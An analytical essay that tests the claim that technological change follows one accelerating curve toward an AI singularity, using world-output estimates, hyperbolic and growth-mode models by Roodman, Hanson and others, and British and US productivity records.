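# Is Technological Change One Accelerating Curve? What Past Industrial Revolutions Can and Cannot Tell Us About AI

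## The claim that technology follows one curve, and how it can be tested

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog essay on the future of artificial intelligence, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman argued that technological progress follows "one smooth curve", an exponential that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. He expected progress to keep accelerating and people to keep up with it, since they are "capable of adapting to almost anything". His only historical evidence for this is a parenthetical remark about job change after the Industrial Revolution, which he took as a sign that people find new things to do and take up new tools quickly.

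As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explained in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the singularity as an unmistakable break at which machine intelligence overtakes humanity and nobody can predict technology any longer. Altman uses the word for a transition that begins while daily life still seems normal. By July 2026 he was telling a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that people can treat each new capability as another sign that such a transition has arrived. Almost any gradual change would then confirm the view, so it has to be split into smaller claims before evidence can count against it.

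### Three claims in one

Altman's argument joins three claims:

- The single-curve claim: successive technological revolutions are parts of one continuous, accelerating path of capability.
- The adaptation claim: societies adjust to new technology at a rate that we can read off the historical record.
- The no-exception claim: AI will stay within the pattern of its predecessors, both in how its capabilities grow and in how people adjust.

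Any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false. If capabilities had doubled on schedule for 250 years, but adjustment had taken five years in one case and eighty in the next for no known reason, and AI then departed from the schedule, only the single-curve claim would be true. If steam, electricity and computing were unrelated bursts, but workers had needed about a generation to change trades each time and had far less time to adjust to AI, only the adaptation claim would be true. And if past episodes had no common curve and no common rate of adjustment, AI could still be one more episode of ordinary size, which is all the no-exception claim requires.

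Even a reliable rate of adaptation might be too slow. If adaptation always takes thirty years and capability doubles every ten, capability will have grown eightfold by the time people have adjusted to the starting point. If capability doubles every two years, it will have grown about 33,000-fold. The adaptation claim holds in both cases, but it offers much comfort only in the first.

Zvi Mowshowitz challenged the no-exception claim in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a reply in his AI newsletter. He did not dispute that people had adapted before, but he argued that they did so with tools that made them more capable, whereas a system that outdoes people at everything will take the new jobs along with the old ones. His example is chess, where people beat machines at first, and then machines beat people. For a short while a person and a machine together could beat a machine alone, but eventually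 the person added nothing. He also observed that people cannot adapt to changes that kill them or take away what they need to live. The objection is strong against Altman because he forecasts superintelligence himself, but much weaker against someone who expects AI to remain a tool.

James Pethokoukis, an economic commentator, raised a different objection when the essay was new. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, he warned that Altman was hardly a disinterested observer, but he leaned towards the "gentle" part because important technologies have taken a while to raise productivity. He also pointed out that the broad economic data, business adoption rates and financial markets of 2025 showed no sign of a short timeline. The evidence that makes the change look gentle therefore also makes Altman's dates look early, since Altman had allowed for robots doing real-world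 tasks in 2027 and perhaps for the start of space colonisation by about 2035.

### The cases, and how many revolutions there were

Four earlier transitions recur often in this argument. The dates and descriptions below come mostly from *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), a paper by Makrehchi, an engineer at Ontario Tech University. The years 1771 and 1971 come from the economist Carlota Perez, as reported in Shortform's *1-Page Book Summary of Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*.

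| Case | Dates | What changed | How far or how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Industrial Revolution | From 1771, into the 19th century | Fossil fuels and machinery broke earlier ceilings on growth | In waves, within political and resource limits |
| Nuclear weapons | From 1945 | A risk to civilisation as a whole | Ordinary life went on under deterrence and treaties |
| Computing | From 1971; personal computers from the late 1970s | Data processing moved from central mainframes to individuals | About 10% of the world's people owned a personal computer by the mid-1990s |
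| Internet | Late 1980s to 2000s | The cost of communication fell almost to zero | About half the world's people were online by 2018 |

Even the dates are imprecise. Makrehchi places the internet revolution in the late 1980s and early 1990s when describing its origin, and in the 1990s and 2000s when describing its effects.

The number of technological revolutions depends on what one counts. In Rescale's *Fireside Chat with Sam Altman*, Altman named three in all of human history, the agricultural, the industrial and the computer revolution, and said he expected AI to be bigger than all of them combined. At an OpenAI Forum event, Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, gave the same list with the internet in place of the computer, and said AI was advancing at unprecedented speed. Economic histories often count three *industrial* revolutions (steam and machinery, then electricity and the combustion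 engine, then computers), and some writers treat AI, robotics and connected devices as a fourth rather than as part of the third. Makrehchi counts four revolutions in the last fifty years alone, brought by personal computers, the internet, mobile phones and AI.

Perez has a stricter criterion for a technological revolution. It must be a cluster of new technologies, products and industries that upsets the economy and drives a long surge of development. In *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms* (Perez, 2009), she aimed partly to find the regularities and breaks in that process. She identifies five revolutions, which began in 1771 (the Industrial Revolution), 1829 (steam and railways), 1875 (steel, electricity and heavy engineering), 1908 (the car and mass production) and 1971 (information and telecommunications).

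The gaps between her dates are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years. They shorten twice, but the last is the longest, which would be unexpected if change were accelerating. On Altman's count the gaps shrink from thousands of years between farming and industry to less than two centuries between industry and the computer. But much of the shrinkage in such lists may come from how events are divided into entries. Recent events look more distinct than remote ones, so someone may give all of farming one entry but list the personal computer and the smartphone separately. A list made that way will show acceleration whatever happened. A list of revolutions is therefore poor evidence for the single-curve claim. Testing the claim requires a quantity that can be measured the same way in 1800 and 2026.

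### Four shapes of growth

Even with such a quantity, "one curve" can mean several things. In the table, four quantities start at 1 and each reaches 2 in year 10.

| Shape | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 17.5 | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: adds 1 every ten years | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Exponential: doubles every ten years | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
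| Hyperbolic: doublings take 10, 5, 2.5 years and so on | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | infinite | – | – |
| S-curve: levels off at a limit of 10 | 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 9.4 |

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, here about 7% a year, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. The standard example is the number of transistors on a chip, which has doubled about every two years for more than fifty years. Fifty years at that rate is twenty-five doublings, which multiply the number by about 33 million. Our World in Data plots this growth as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the value by the same factor.

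In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. The quantity in the table grows at 5% a year when it is 1, 10% when it is 2 and 20% when it is 4. The first doubling takes about 10 years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Since 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... = 20, the formula gives an infinite value at year 20. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic formula that fits the past well must stop fitting before the date when it reaches infinity. An S-curve is close to exponential at first, then slows as it nears its limit.

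In year 10 the four rows are identical, and in year 15 three of them are still close. Someone measuring a technology early, with the usual errors, cannot tell an S-curve from an exponential, though the two differ sevenfold by year 60. A series of S-curves can also look like a single exponential if each new technology takes off as the last one levels out, then reaches a higher ceiling. The path stays smooth only as long as the next technology arrives on time.

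Altman's remark that the curve looks vertical ahead and flat behind is correct for an exponential. On a curve that doubles every decade, the next ten years always bring as much increase as all of the past put together, so the impression that growth is about to soar is not evidence that the present is unusual. But he also described loops that feed on themselves: AI that speeds up AI research, profits that pay for more data centres, and robots that build robots. If people could do a decade's research in a year, he wrote, the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different". A single exponential has a constant percentage growth rate. If that rate rises, growth is either hyperbolic or has jumped from one exponential to a steeper one, and researchers have fitted both patterns to world output over thousands of years. A smooth exponential would make the 2030s about as disruptive, in proportion,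 as earlier decades, while a rising rate would make them more disruptive.

### What to measure, and what to compare it with

Evidence about a technology can concern its capability (what it can do), its adoption (how widely people use it) or adaptation (how far firms, workers and laws have reorganised around it). Altman himself described the gaps between these in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), which he wrote with OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki a year after his essay. Their first example is a rural American town that got electricity in the 1920s. The light worked from the first evening, but the pumps, refrigerators and radios that changed daily life came as access spread, and they reached people unevenly. They added that cars became broadly beneficial only once societies had introduced seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. A capability curve alone cannot show how long adoption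 and adaptation will take.

Electricity and steam are *general-purpose technologies*, meaning they have many uses and prompt further inventions across the economy. Achiam and Makrehchi both put AI in this class. Nuclear weapons fall outside it because they had few uses, despite their enormous destructive power. We can therefore learn something about treaties from them, but almost nothing about how firms adopt new tools.

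Economists usually measure technical progress in a whole economy by *total factor productivity*, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Suppose that output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1.5%, and that a third of income goes to capital and two-thirds to labour. Weighted by those shares, extra capital accounts for one percentage point of growth and extra labour for another. The remaining percentage point is growth in total factor productivity. Because it is a remainder, it also includes the effects of better management, changes in how hard firms run their machines, and measurement errors.

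Taking the *outside view* means forecasting from the record of similar past cases instead of the details of the present one. The difficulty is choosing which cases and what period to look at, and the Industrial Revolution shows how much that choice can change the conclusion. Altman cited it as reassurance in 2025. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that AI could become a new renaissance or "a new industrial revolution of upheaval and disarray" (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). Koopman (2026) replied in *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance* that Altman had the comparison backwards. Around 1800, one in three English children died before the age of five, compared with about one in 200 today. By contrast, an English builder's daily wage bought less food in 1600, after the Renaissance, than it had in 1475.

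These readings are compatible because Koopman compares the start and end of a two-century period, while "upheaval" describes the decades in between. His figures don't show how long the first generations waited for their share, which is what a worker in 2026 would want to know. Altman's other statements also separate the long run from the transition. According to Fortune (2026), he said in December 2025 that he was "not a long-term jobs doomer", but he expected the next few years to be "a painful adjustment". By September 2026 he was telling Axios, in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", which is hard to reconcile with the no-exception claim. Yet a few weeks later, in a Stanford interview that Mint covered in *Sam Altman’s ‘chronic disappointment’ with MBA students*, he rejected talk of a "job apocalypse" and thought that change might come more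 slowly than some forecasts suggest.

### Three analogies at once

Makrehchi addresses the problem of choosing a comparison by using three together. He compares AI with nuclear technology to assess risk, because both can do irreversible harm on a global scale and both have peaceful and hostile uses. But he notes that fission needs rare materials and complex plants, whereas anyone can copy an AI model cheaply once its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are out, so treaties like those for nuclear technology may be too slow. He uses the Industrial Revolution to assess transformation, and expects long-run growth, with displacement coming before widespread benefit. He stresses continuity by treating AI as the latest stage in fifty years of computing, in which each wave built on the one before, costs fell, use spread widely and production stayed with a few firms.

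This usefully ties each comparison to a particular question, but the evidence is weaker than the scheme. For instance, Makrehchi calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in history because generative AI reached hundreds of millions of users within one or two years. He compares that with the share of people who owned a computer, went online or had a smartphone. Buying a computer in 1985 was a large expense, while trying a chatbot takes a few minutes on a device the user already has, so AI spread quickly partly because these earlier technologies were already in place.

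He also argues that history holds no true singularity, since institutions absorbed every past shock. His examples include the Black Death and the Columbian Exchange, the transfer of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the Old World after 1492. States and markets outlasted both, but much of the population of Europe, and later of the Americas, died. The survival of institutions therefore doesn't establish the adaptation claim as Altman makes it, which is about people.

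More useful for testing are the five signs by which Makrehchi would tell whether AI is leaving the historical pattern:

- simple scaling models stop predicting performance;
- systems improve their own training without human oversight;
- harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can contain it;
- computing power, energy and data stop being bottlenecks;
- change overwhelms labour markets, schools and law within months, where they would otherwise adapt within years.

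The first sign bears on the single-curve claim, and the signs about audits and labour markets bear on adaptation. Self-improvement and the end of bottlenecks would count against the no-exception claim. Makrehchi sets no thresholds for any of these signs, and the choice between months and years leaves out decades, the most common case in his own survey. By his account, printing took decades both to spread and to govern.

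## World output over thousands of years

World output, the value of everything people produce in a year, is one of the few quantities with estimates for both 10,000 BCE and the present. Its earliest doublings may have taken thousands of years, and the latest took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. That rules out a single exponential for the whole of history. Hyperbolic growth fits better, and so does a series of exponentials, each much steeper than the last. Researchers have reached both conclusions from nearly the same figures, so much depends on how reliable those figures are.

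### How researchers estimate ancient output

Nobody recorded world output in 10,000 BCE, so researchers estimate it by multiplying a guess at population by a guess at income per person. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) sets out each step of such a series. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman assumed a subsistence income of $400 a year, which for about 4 million people gives a world output of $1.6 billion. David Roodman wrote the paper at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. It appeared on the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026, but its data end in 2019.

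He mostly used the economic historian Angus Maddison's income estimates for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and later dates. To fill the gaps before 1500, he assumed that income rose and fell with population, which produces at least one known mistake. His series shows income per person falling from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, the century of the Black Death, but historians think average income in Europe rose after the plague.

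The population figures are less certain than they look. Published estimates for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but later authors often copied or adjusted earlier estimates, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. Roodman borrowed error ranges from a database built for climate modelling: ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for the year 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. He then gave the oldest figures about a third as much weight as the newest.

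On these assumptions, income per person rose from $400 to $566 between 10,000 BCE and 1500, or by about two-fifths in 11,500 years. Estimates of world output before 1500 therefore mostly reflect population. They can show that the world fed more and more people, but they provide little evidence of whether tools improved smoothly or in bursts, which is what the single-curve claim is about.

### A growth rate that rises with size

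The one-curve model is a single equation:

growth rate of y = s × y^B

Here y is population or output, s is a constant, and B sets how strongly the growth rate depends on y. If B is 0, the growth rate is always s and growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling y doubles the growth rate. Any B above 0 gives hyperbolic growth, because each doubling of y multiplies the growth rate by 2^B and so shortens the next doubling by the same factor.

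Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, because its members compete for food. The three engineers argued that people can talk to each other and form coalitions against nature, so that a larger population might live better and grow faster. Their formula was:

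population = 179 billion ÷ (years left until late 2026)^0.99

The formula gives an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, with a stated margin of five and a half years. Since the exponent is almost 1, population roughly doubles each time the number of years left until that date halves. The formula's typical error over two thousand years was about 7%.

World population kept to this schedule for three decades. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, noted that it was still ahead of the formula in 1994, while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts the start of the shortfall at around 1993. The gap then widened quickly. For the beginning of 2026, the formula gives about 205 billion people, but the actual population is a little over 8 billion. Von Foerster and colleagues had wanted governments to roughly halve the birth rate, which is now slightly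 below half its 1960 level. The United Nations expects population to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026). The formula closely fit two thousand years of data, but that fit did not indicate that the pattern would end within a few decades.

The economist Michael Kremer worked out in 1993 why growth might have followed such a curve at all. His argument, which Roodman builds on, goes like this:

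- More people have more ideas. Using an idea does not use it up, so everyone can benefit from each one.
- A world with twice as many people therefore improves its technology twice as fast, in percentage terms.
- In a poor farming world, better technology feeds more children, and income per person soon falls back to subsistence.
- Population then grows as fast as technology allows, and a population twice as large grows twice as fast. That is the equation with B equal to 1.

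Kremer fitted this to population estimates from a million years ago to 1960 and got a B of 1.22. Farming and steam power need no separate explanation in his account, since both came from the same loop between people and ideas. But the loop depends on extra output turning into extra people, and that link weakened after 1960.

### Roodman's fit, worked through

Roodman applied the equation to output and added random shocks, so that an epidemic in one century could delay all later growth. Using data going back to 10,000 BCE, he estimated B at 0.55, give or take 0.05. When he ran the fitted model forward many times from 10,000 BCE, the historical figures mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. The model's median date for output becoming infinite was 2047.

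In a post for Open Philanthropy, Roodman put world output at $74 trillion in 2019, twice the figure for 2000. With B at 0.55, each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before (1 ÷ 2^0.55).

| Period | Years to double | Output at the end | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2019 | 19 | $74 trillion | 3.7% |
| 2019–2032 | 13 | $148 trillion | 5.5% |
| 2032–2041 | 8.9 | $296 trillion | 8.1% |
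| 2041–2047 | 6.1 | $592 trillion | 12% |
| 2047–2051 | 4.1 | $1,184 trillion | 18% |

The infinite series of doublings would take a total of 19 ÷ (1 − 0.683), or about 60 years. If the series starts in 2000, output would become infinite around 2060.

This is thirteen years later than Roodman's median because the example starts from how fast the economy really grew, while he estimated s and B from the whole of the past 12,000 years. On a curve that reaches infinity in 2047, output would have doubled in the 13 years before 2019. It took 19. An economy of that size was growing more slowly than the long record suggested it should, and the fitted model assumes that it will return to the faster pace at once. (The random shocks also mean that 2047 is the middle of a range, with a standard error of eight years.)

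Roodman's fitted model puts the chance that output never explodes to infinity at about 1 in 10^69, if its equation holds forever. He took this result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a forecast, since infinite output would break the laws of physics. In one simulation, he added natural resources that production depletes. Output shot up as before, then crashed to zero after the resources ran out.

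He also questioned economists' tendency to treat steady growth as normal and acceleration as strange. Textbook models produce steady growth only because they assume that some input, such as technology, grows at a steady rate for reasons outside the model. If people, machines and ideas all depend on output, growth usually fades away or speeds up without limit. This is a good reason not to treat the last two centuries as normal, but it doesn't show that the acceleration will resume.

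The model's errors come in runs, which weakens the case for a single curve. Compared with what the model predicts from each previous figure, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was progressively higher in the predicted range, and its position in that range has fallen steadily since 1960. When Roodman used only the data up to 1700, the model gave about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as that of 1820. One such miss would mean little, but random shocks shouldn't push output in the same direction for a century, so the equation is missing something that lasts for decades.

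The other weakness is that the equation does badly on income per person, which is arguably closer to technology than total output is. Roodman fitted it to income per person for the world and for France, which he used to represent the most advanced economies. In both cases, income in the typical simulated history reached infinity before 6600 BCE. He had warned that the model suits totals better than averages, but much of the smoothness of the total output curve still seems to come from population.

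### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson used similar data to argue for separate jumps. In the May 2000 revision, he fitted three growth modes, each an ordinary exponential, to world output over two million years.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
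| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 152 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times | more than 9.2 |

The speed-up for hunting is relative to the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years before people appeared.

Hanson argued that many things grow faster than the economy for a while, then slow down because the economy is too small to support them. Very rarely, one of them changes the economy so much that everything else speeds up to match. Such a process may exist on a small scale long before it noticeably affects total output. He suggested that science was the process behind the industrial mode. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double.

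The late date for industry comes from how he joined the modes. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour and replaced it fairly sharply. But industry and farming helped each other, so the fitted transition between them is very slow and reaches its midpoint only in 2020.

To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that it would speed growth up by about as much as earlier ones did. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by the earlier speedups of 246, 152 and 144 gives 1.3, 2.2 and 2.3 weeks. These results match his own apart from a rounding difference in the middle one, and they mean the economy would double every nine to sixteen days. In the abstract of his December 2000 revision, Hanson similarly wrote that each mode grew a hundred times faster than its predecessor, and that a new one might have a doubling time measured in days. A factor of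 exactly 100 would give 23 days. He was right to say only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode.

The predicted next doubling time depends heavily on the formula. Hanson also tried adding four exponentials together. That version has an extra growth mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, so industry arrives in two smaller steps. It puts the next doubling time anywhere from 0.05 to four years. The two versions have average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, a difference too small to settle whether world output would double in two weeks or four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an earlier note (Hanson 1998), gave a range of one month to four years.

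Hanson tested the method by using only data up to 1900 to predict growth over the next century. Output rose 37-fold. The four-exponential version predicted a 35-fold rise, while the three-mode version, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold. The three-mode version got the new doubling time almost exactly right but put the transition forty years too late. Hanson concluded that the method predicts growth rates better than it predicts when transitions happen.

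The oldest data are a more serious problem. The doubling time for hunting depends heavily on an estimate that about 10,000 people were alive two million years ago. Roodman pointed out that this number comes from genetic evidence about the breeding population from which modern people descend, so it may leave out others alive at the time. Hanson's only other figure from before 10,000 BCE was half a million people, from a 1984 paper, but Roodman multiplied that paper's population density by its land area and got 9.65 million. So one of the three speed-ups in the forecast relies on a figure that may be badly wrong, and another compares an economy with the evolution of brains.

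### How much the early data can support

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed the evidence for the one-curve model and found very little. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He thought that growth had clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that almost nothing showed that this continued an older trend. A single late increase in the growth rate fits the evidence at least as well as one accelerating curve does.

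He also looked at archaeological series that use the number of radiocarbon-dated finds as a proxy for population. These suggest that farming brought separate bursts of growth to different regions at different times. Adding the regions together could hide these bursts in a smooth world total. He questioned whether new ideas contributed as much to growth before 1500 as Kremer's loop requires, since much of that growth may have come from clearing land and spreading known crops.

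In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the year 1 are too poor to show whether growth sped up between then and 1500. An error by a factor of 1.5 would be enough to erase the acceleration. But he thought this removed only one piece of evidence for a single accelerating curve. He argued that a model with three separate exponentials has more parameters to adjust, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it, and that it fits very badly since 1500, where the data are best.

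Christiano also offered a calculation that doesn't need precise data. Suppose output grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the 10,000 years before the year 1. If the population started at 4 million and income per person stayed constant, the world would have had 52 billion people by the year 1. Growth must therefore have been slower in the earlier period. But if output only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same reasoning gives 400 million people in the year 1, which is high but no longer absurd. The conclusion therefore depends on one unreliable number, as Garfinkel had said.

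In his reply, Roodman agreed with more than he disputed. He thought it quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes, and he took seriously the possibility that those episodes are all in the past. The radiocarbon work was his favourite part of the essay. His main complaint was that Garfinkel mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to size, with B equal to 1. A curve with a B of 0.55 also speeds up and reaches infinity, so evidence against a B of 1 is not evidence against acceleration. Garfinkel's own estimate of B from population data up to 1700 ranged from −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both steady growth and quite strong acceleration.

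Roodman also objected that critics call one model a better fit than another without saying how random errors should behave, since any curve fits if the errors can be anything. This is a reasonable demand, and his own paper meets it better than the others do. But his formal test rejected only a constant growth rate for all of history, which hardly anyone defends. As Garfinkel noted, the more interesting alternative is a single increase in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution.

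The early record seems too weak to establish either the single curve or distinct growth modes. It does support the looser claim that growth was very slow for thousands of years and then became much faster within a few centuries.

### The slowdown since about 1960

The data after 1960 are much better, and they fit neither model well. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 by the late 2010s. Richer societies had stopped turning extra output into extra people, which broke the loop in Kremer's argument. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, attributes the failure of the predicted singularity to this change. Machines made up for some of the lost population growth, but they did not produce new researchers as more births had.

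In the one-curve model, the slowdown delays the date at which the curve reaches infinity. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2000) found a date of about 2052 for both population and output. The other fits give quite different years.

| Fit | Quantity | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, data to 1958 | Population | 2026 |
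| Hanson's hyperbolic curve, which he rejected | Output | 2004 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population and output | 2052, give or take 10 years |
| Roodman, data to 2000 | Output | 2031 |
| Roodman, data to 2019 | Output | 2047 |
| Roodman, data to 2019 | Population | 2175 |

The two Roodman fits for output are the most informative. The second uses nineteen more years of data and puts the median date of the explosion sixteen years later, in 2060, so the explosion came only three years closer. To stay on even this later path, output would have to double between 2019 and 2032, which requires growth of 5.5% a year. World growth has recently been nearer 3%.

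Steady growth is less of a problem for the idea of growth modes, since each mode is supposed to be steady, but it fits poorly with the version Hanson preferred, in which growth was still rising. His formula gives the average of the old and new growth rates at the midpoint of a transition, which for 2020 is about 5.5% a year. The world economy grew 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. However, Hanson's data came from the economist Brad De Long, who had added an allowance for better and more varied goods. Including that allowance, worth about 0.7 percentage points a year, raises the 3.7% to only 4.4%.

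The simplest of the three readings, a single late break followed by roughly steady growth, fares best. But it had the advantage of being proposed after the slowdown, while von Foerster's formula and Hanson's modes were tested against data that did not exist when they were proposed. National productivity records can test it more closely, because they separate the effect of better technology from that of a larger workforce.

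### Why separate jumps do not rule out another

Hanson concluded that if past growth came in separate jumps, the jumps are not over. He suggested that a new mode of growth may need an economy of a certain size, or that the number of chances to discover one may rise with the size of the economy. The time between jumps should then be measured in doublings of output instead of years.

The estimated odds of another jump in growth depend heavily on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of world output. Two jumps in about 12,000 years make one every 6,000 years, or less than a 2% chance per century. By Hanson's count, hunting lasted for 8.9 doublings and farming for 7.6, and eight doublings at the recent pace take only about 150 years. Industry has already had more than nine. But the same count implied that the next jump would come in 1976 or 1996, which is a reason to doubt the method.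 Other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120. Two or three past cases are too few to show which measure is right.

A series of jumps can also lead to infinite output in a finite time, as the single curve does. If each mode lasts for about eight doublings and is a hundred times faster than the one before, it takes about a hundredth of the time, so even infinitely many modes would fit into a finite period. Roodman made this point against those who find the episodic view more reassuring. Hanson expected the economy to meet physical limits within a few decades of the next jump, and did not project anything close to an infinite series.

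If growth sped up late in history because of particular causes, such as fossil fuels or organised science, that would give no reason to expect a regular sequence of accelerations. Another cause might still have the same effect, and the usual candidate is AI that carries out research. Open Philanthropy argued in a report on explosive growth that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out faster growth in the future, because growth has sped up before and nobody fully understands why.

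Steady world growth in 2026 is also weak evidence that growth will stay steady in the years just ahead. In Hanson's illustration of a jump to a new growth mode, the growth rate rises by less than 0.4% of its usual level in 2040 and by 6% of that level in 2041. A growth rate of 4% would become about 4.2% in 2041, a change few statisticians would notice. By 2047, the economy in his illustration has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

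## Productivity records from Britain, the United States and other industrial economies

If growth sped up once, around the Industrial Revolution, and then stayed roughly steady, that pattern should be clearest in the countries that led the world in technology. Their records are also much better than the estimates for the world as a whole. Economic historians have estimated British output per person for every year since 1252, and US total factor productivity for every year since 1890. In Britain, the acceleration began earlier and built up more slowly than the word "revolution" implies. In the United States, productivity has risen by about the same amount each year since the 1930s, so its percentage growth rate has fallen.

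### How sharp the break was in Britain

In the 1960s, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British income per person grew by about 0.5% a year between 1760 and 1800 and by about 1.6% a year between 1800 and 1830. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised such estimates in the 1980s and defended their revisions in *Output Growth and the British Industrial Revolution* (1992). Crafts put growth at about 0.2% and 0.5% a year for the two periods, roughly a third of the earlier estimates.

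Much of the revision came from the weight given to cotton, which grew far faster than other industries. Suppose that one industry grows by 10% a year and the rest of the economy by 1%. The whole economy grows by 1.9% if that industry makes up a tenth of output, but by only about 1.3% if it makes up 3%. Crafts and Harley thought that earlier researchers had treated cotton as too typical of British industry.

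The same arithmetic applied to American computing two centuries later. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, Oliner and Sichel (2000) estimated that between 1996 and 1999 total factor productivity rose by 45% a year in semiconductor manufacturing and by about 17% a year in computer manufacturing. The two industries together produced 2.5% of business output, so productivity in the whole business sector grew by only 1.16% a year.

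In *Editor's Introduction*, his survey of the new economic history, Mokyr described a growing but not universal consensus that early British growth was slower than people had supposed. Some historians wanted to drop the term "Industrial Revolution". Clark defended a sharp break in his handbook chapter *The Industrial Revolution*. In his account, growth in measured efficiency rose from close to zero to close to 1% a year, apparently within fifty years of 1800. The two views are partly compatible, since fifty years is longer than most working lives but very short beside the whole of human history, which is Clark's comparison. A slow start also fits another of Crafts's findings, reported in the IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), that steam brought gains only after 1830 because the industries that used it early were a small part of the economy.

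Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, dated the break in another way, using wages, population and days worked in England between 1250 and 1870. Wages alone would be misleading, because the Black Death raised them without any improvement in technology. It left fewer workers on the same land, so each one produced and earned more. They therefore estimated how far wages fell when population rose, and counted as productivity growth only the changes that population could not explain. They found no productivity growth before 1600 but sustained growth from then on, well over a century before the usual date of the Industrial Revolution.

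Their growth rates are less certain than their starting date. In the 2021 version, productivity grew by 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810 and by 18% a decade after that. A later version, which allows for land becoming less important in production, gives 2% a decade up to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. In that version, much of the faster output growth of the Industrial Revolution comes from this move away from land. The same economists thus cut their estimate of productivity growth after 1810 by more than two-thirds when they changed one assumption. This uncertainty carries over to any use of the Industrial Revolution to estimate how much a new technology can speed up growth.

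### Equal steps instead of equal percentages

Since Robert Solow's work in the 1950s, economists have usually assumed that total factor productivity grows by a fairly steady percentage. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, proposed that it grows by a fairly steady *amount*:

- exponential model: next year's productivity = this year's × (1 + g)
- additive model: next year's productivity = this year's + b

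With US productivity set at 1 in 1947, b is about 0.025, so the first year's increase is about 2.5%. By 1987 productivity has reached 2, and the same yearly increase is only 1.25% of that level. The last two columns of the table show growth at constant rates of 2.5%, the initial rate, and 1.36%, the average Philippon later reported for 1947–2019.

| Year | Additive: level | Additive: growth rate | Steady 2.5%: level | Steady 1.36%: level |
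|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.0 | 2.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1967 | 1.5 | 1.7% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 1987 | 2.0 | 1.25% | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 2007 | 2.5 | 1.0% | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 2019 | 2.8 | 0.9% | 5.9 | 2.6 |

Someone who expected the growth rate of the late 1940s to last would have predicted more than twice the productivity that the United States had in 2019. An exponential at the average rate ends close to the actual 2019 level, but only because that average includes the later slowdown, and it is too low in the years between. The exponential and additive models therefore differ mainly in the shape of the path, and economists need long records to see the difference. Starting from 1 with 2% growth, the exponential model gives 1.219 after ten years, while the additive model, which adds 0.02 each year, gives 1.200. If measurements are typically off by 0.01, ten years is about the minimum for telling the models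 apart.

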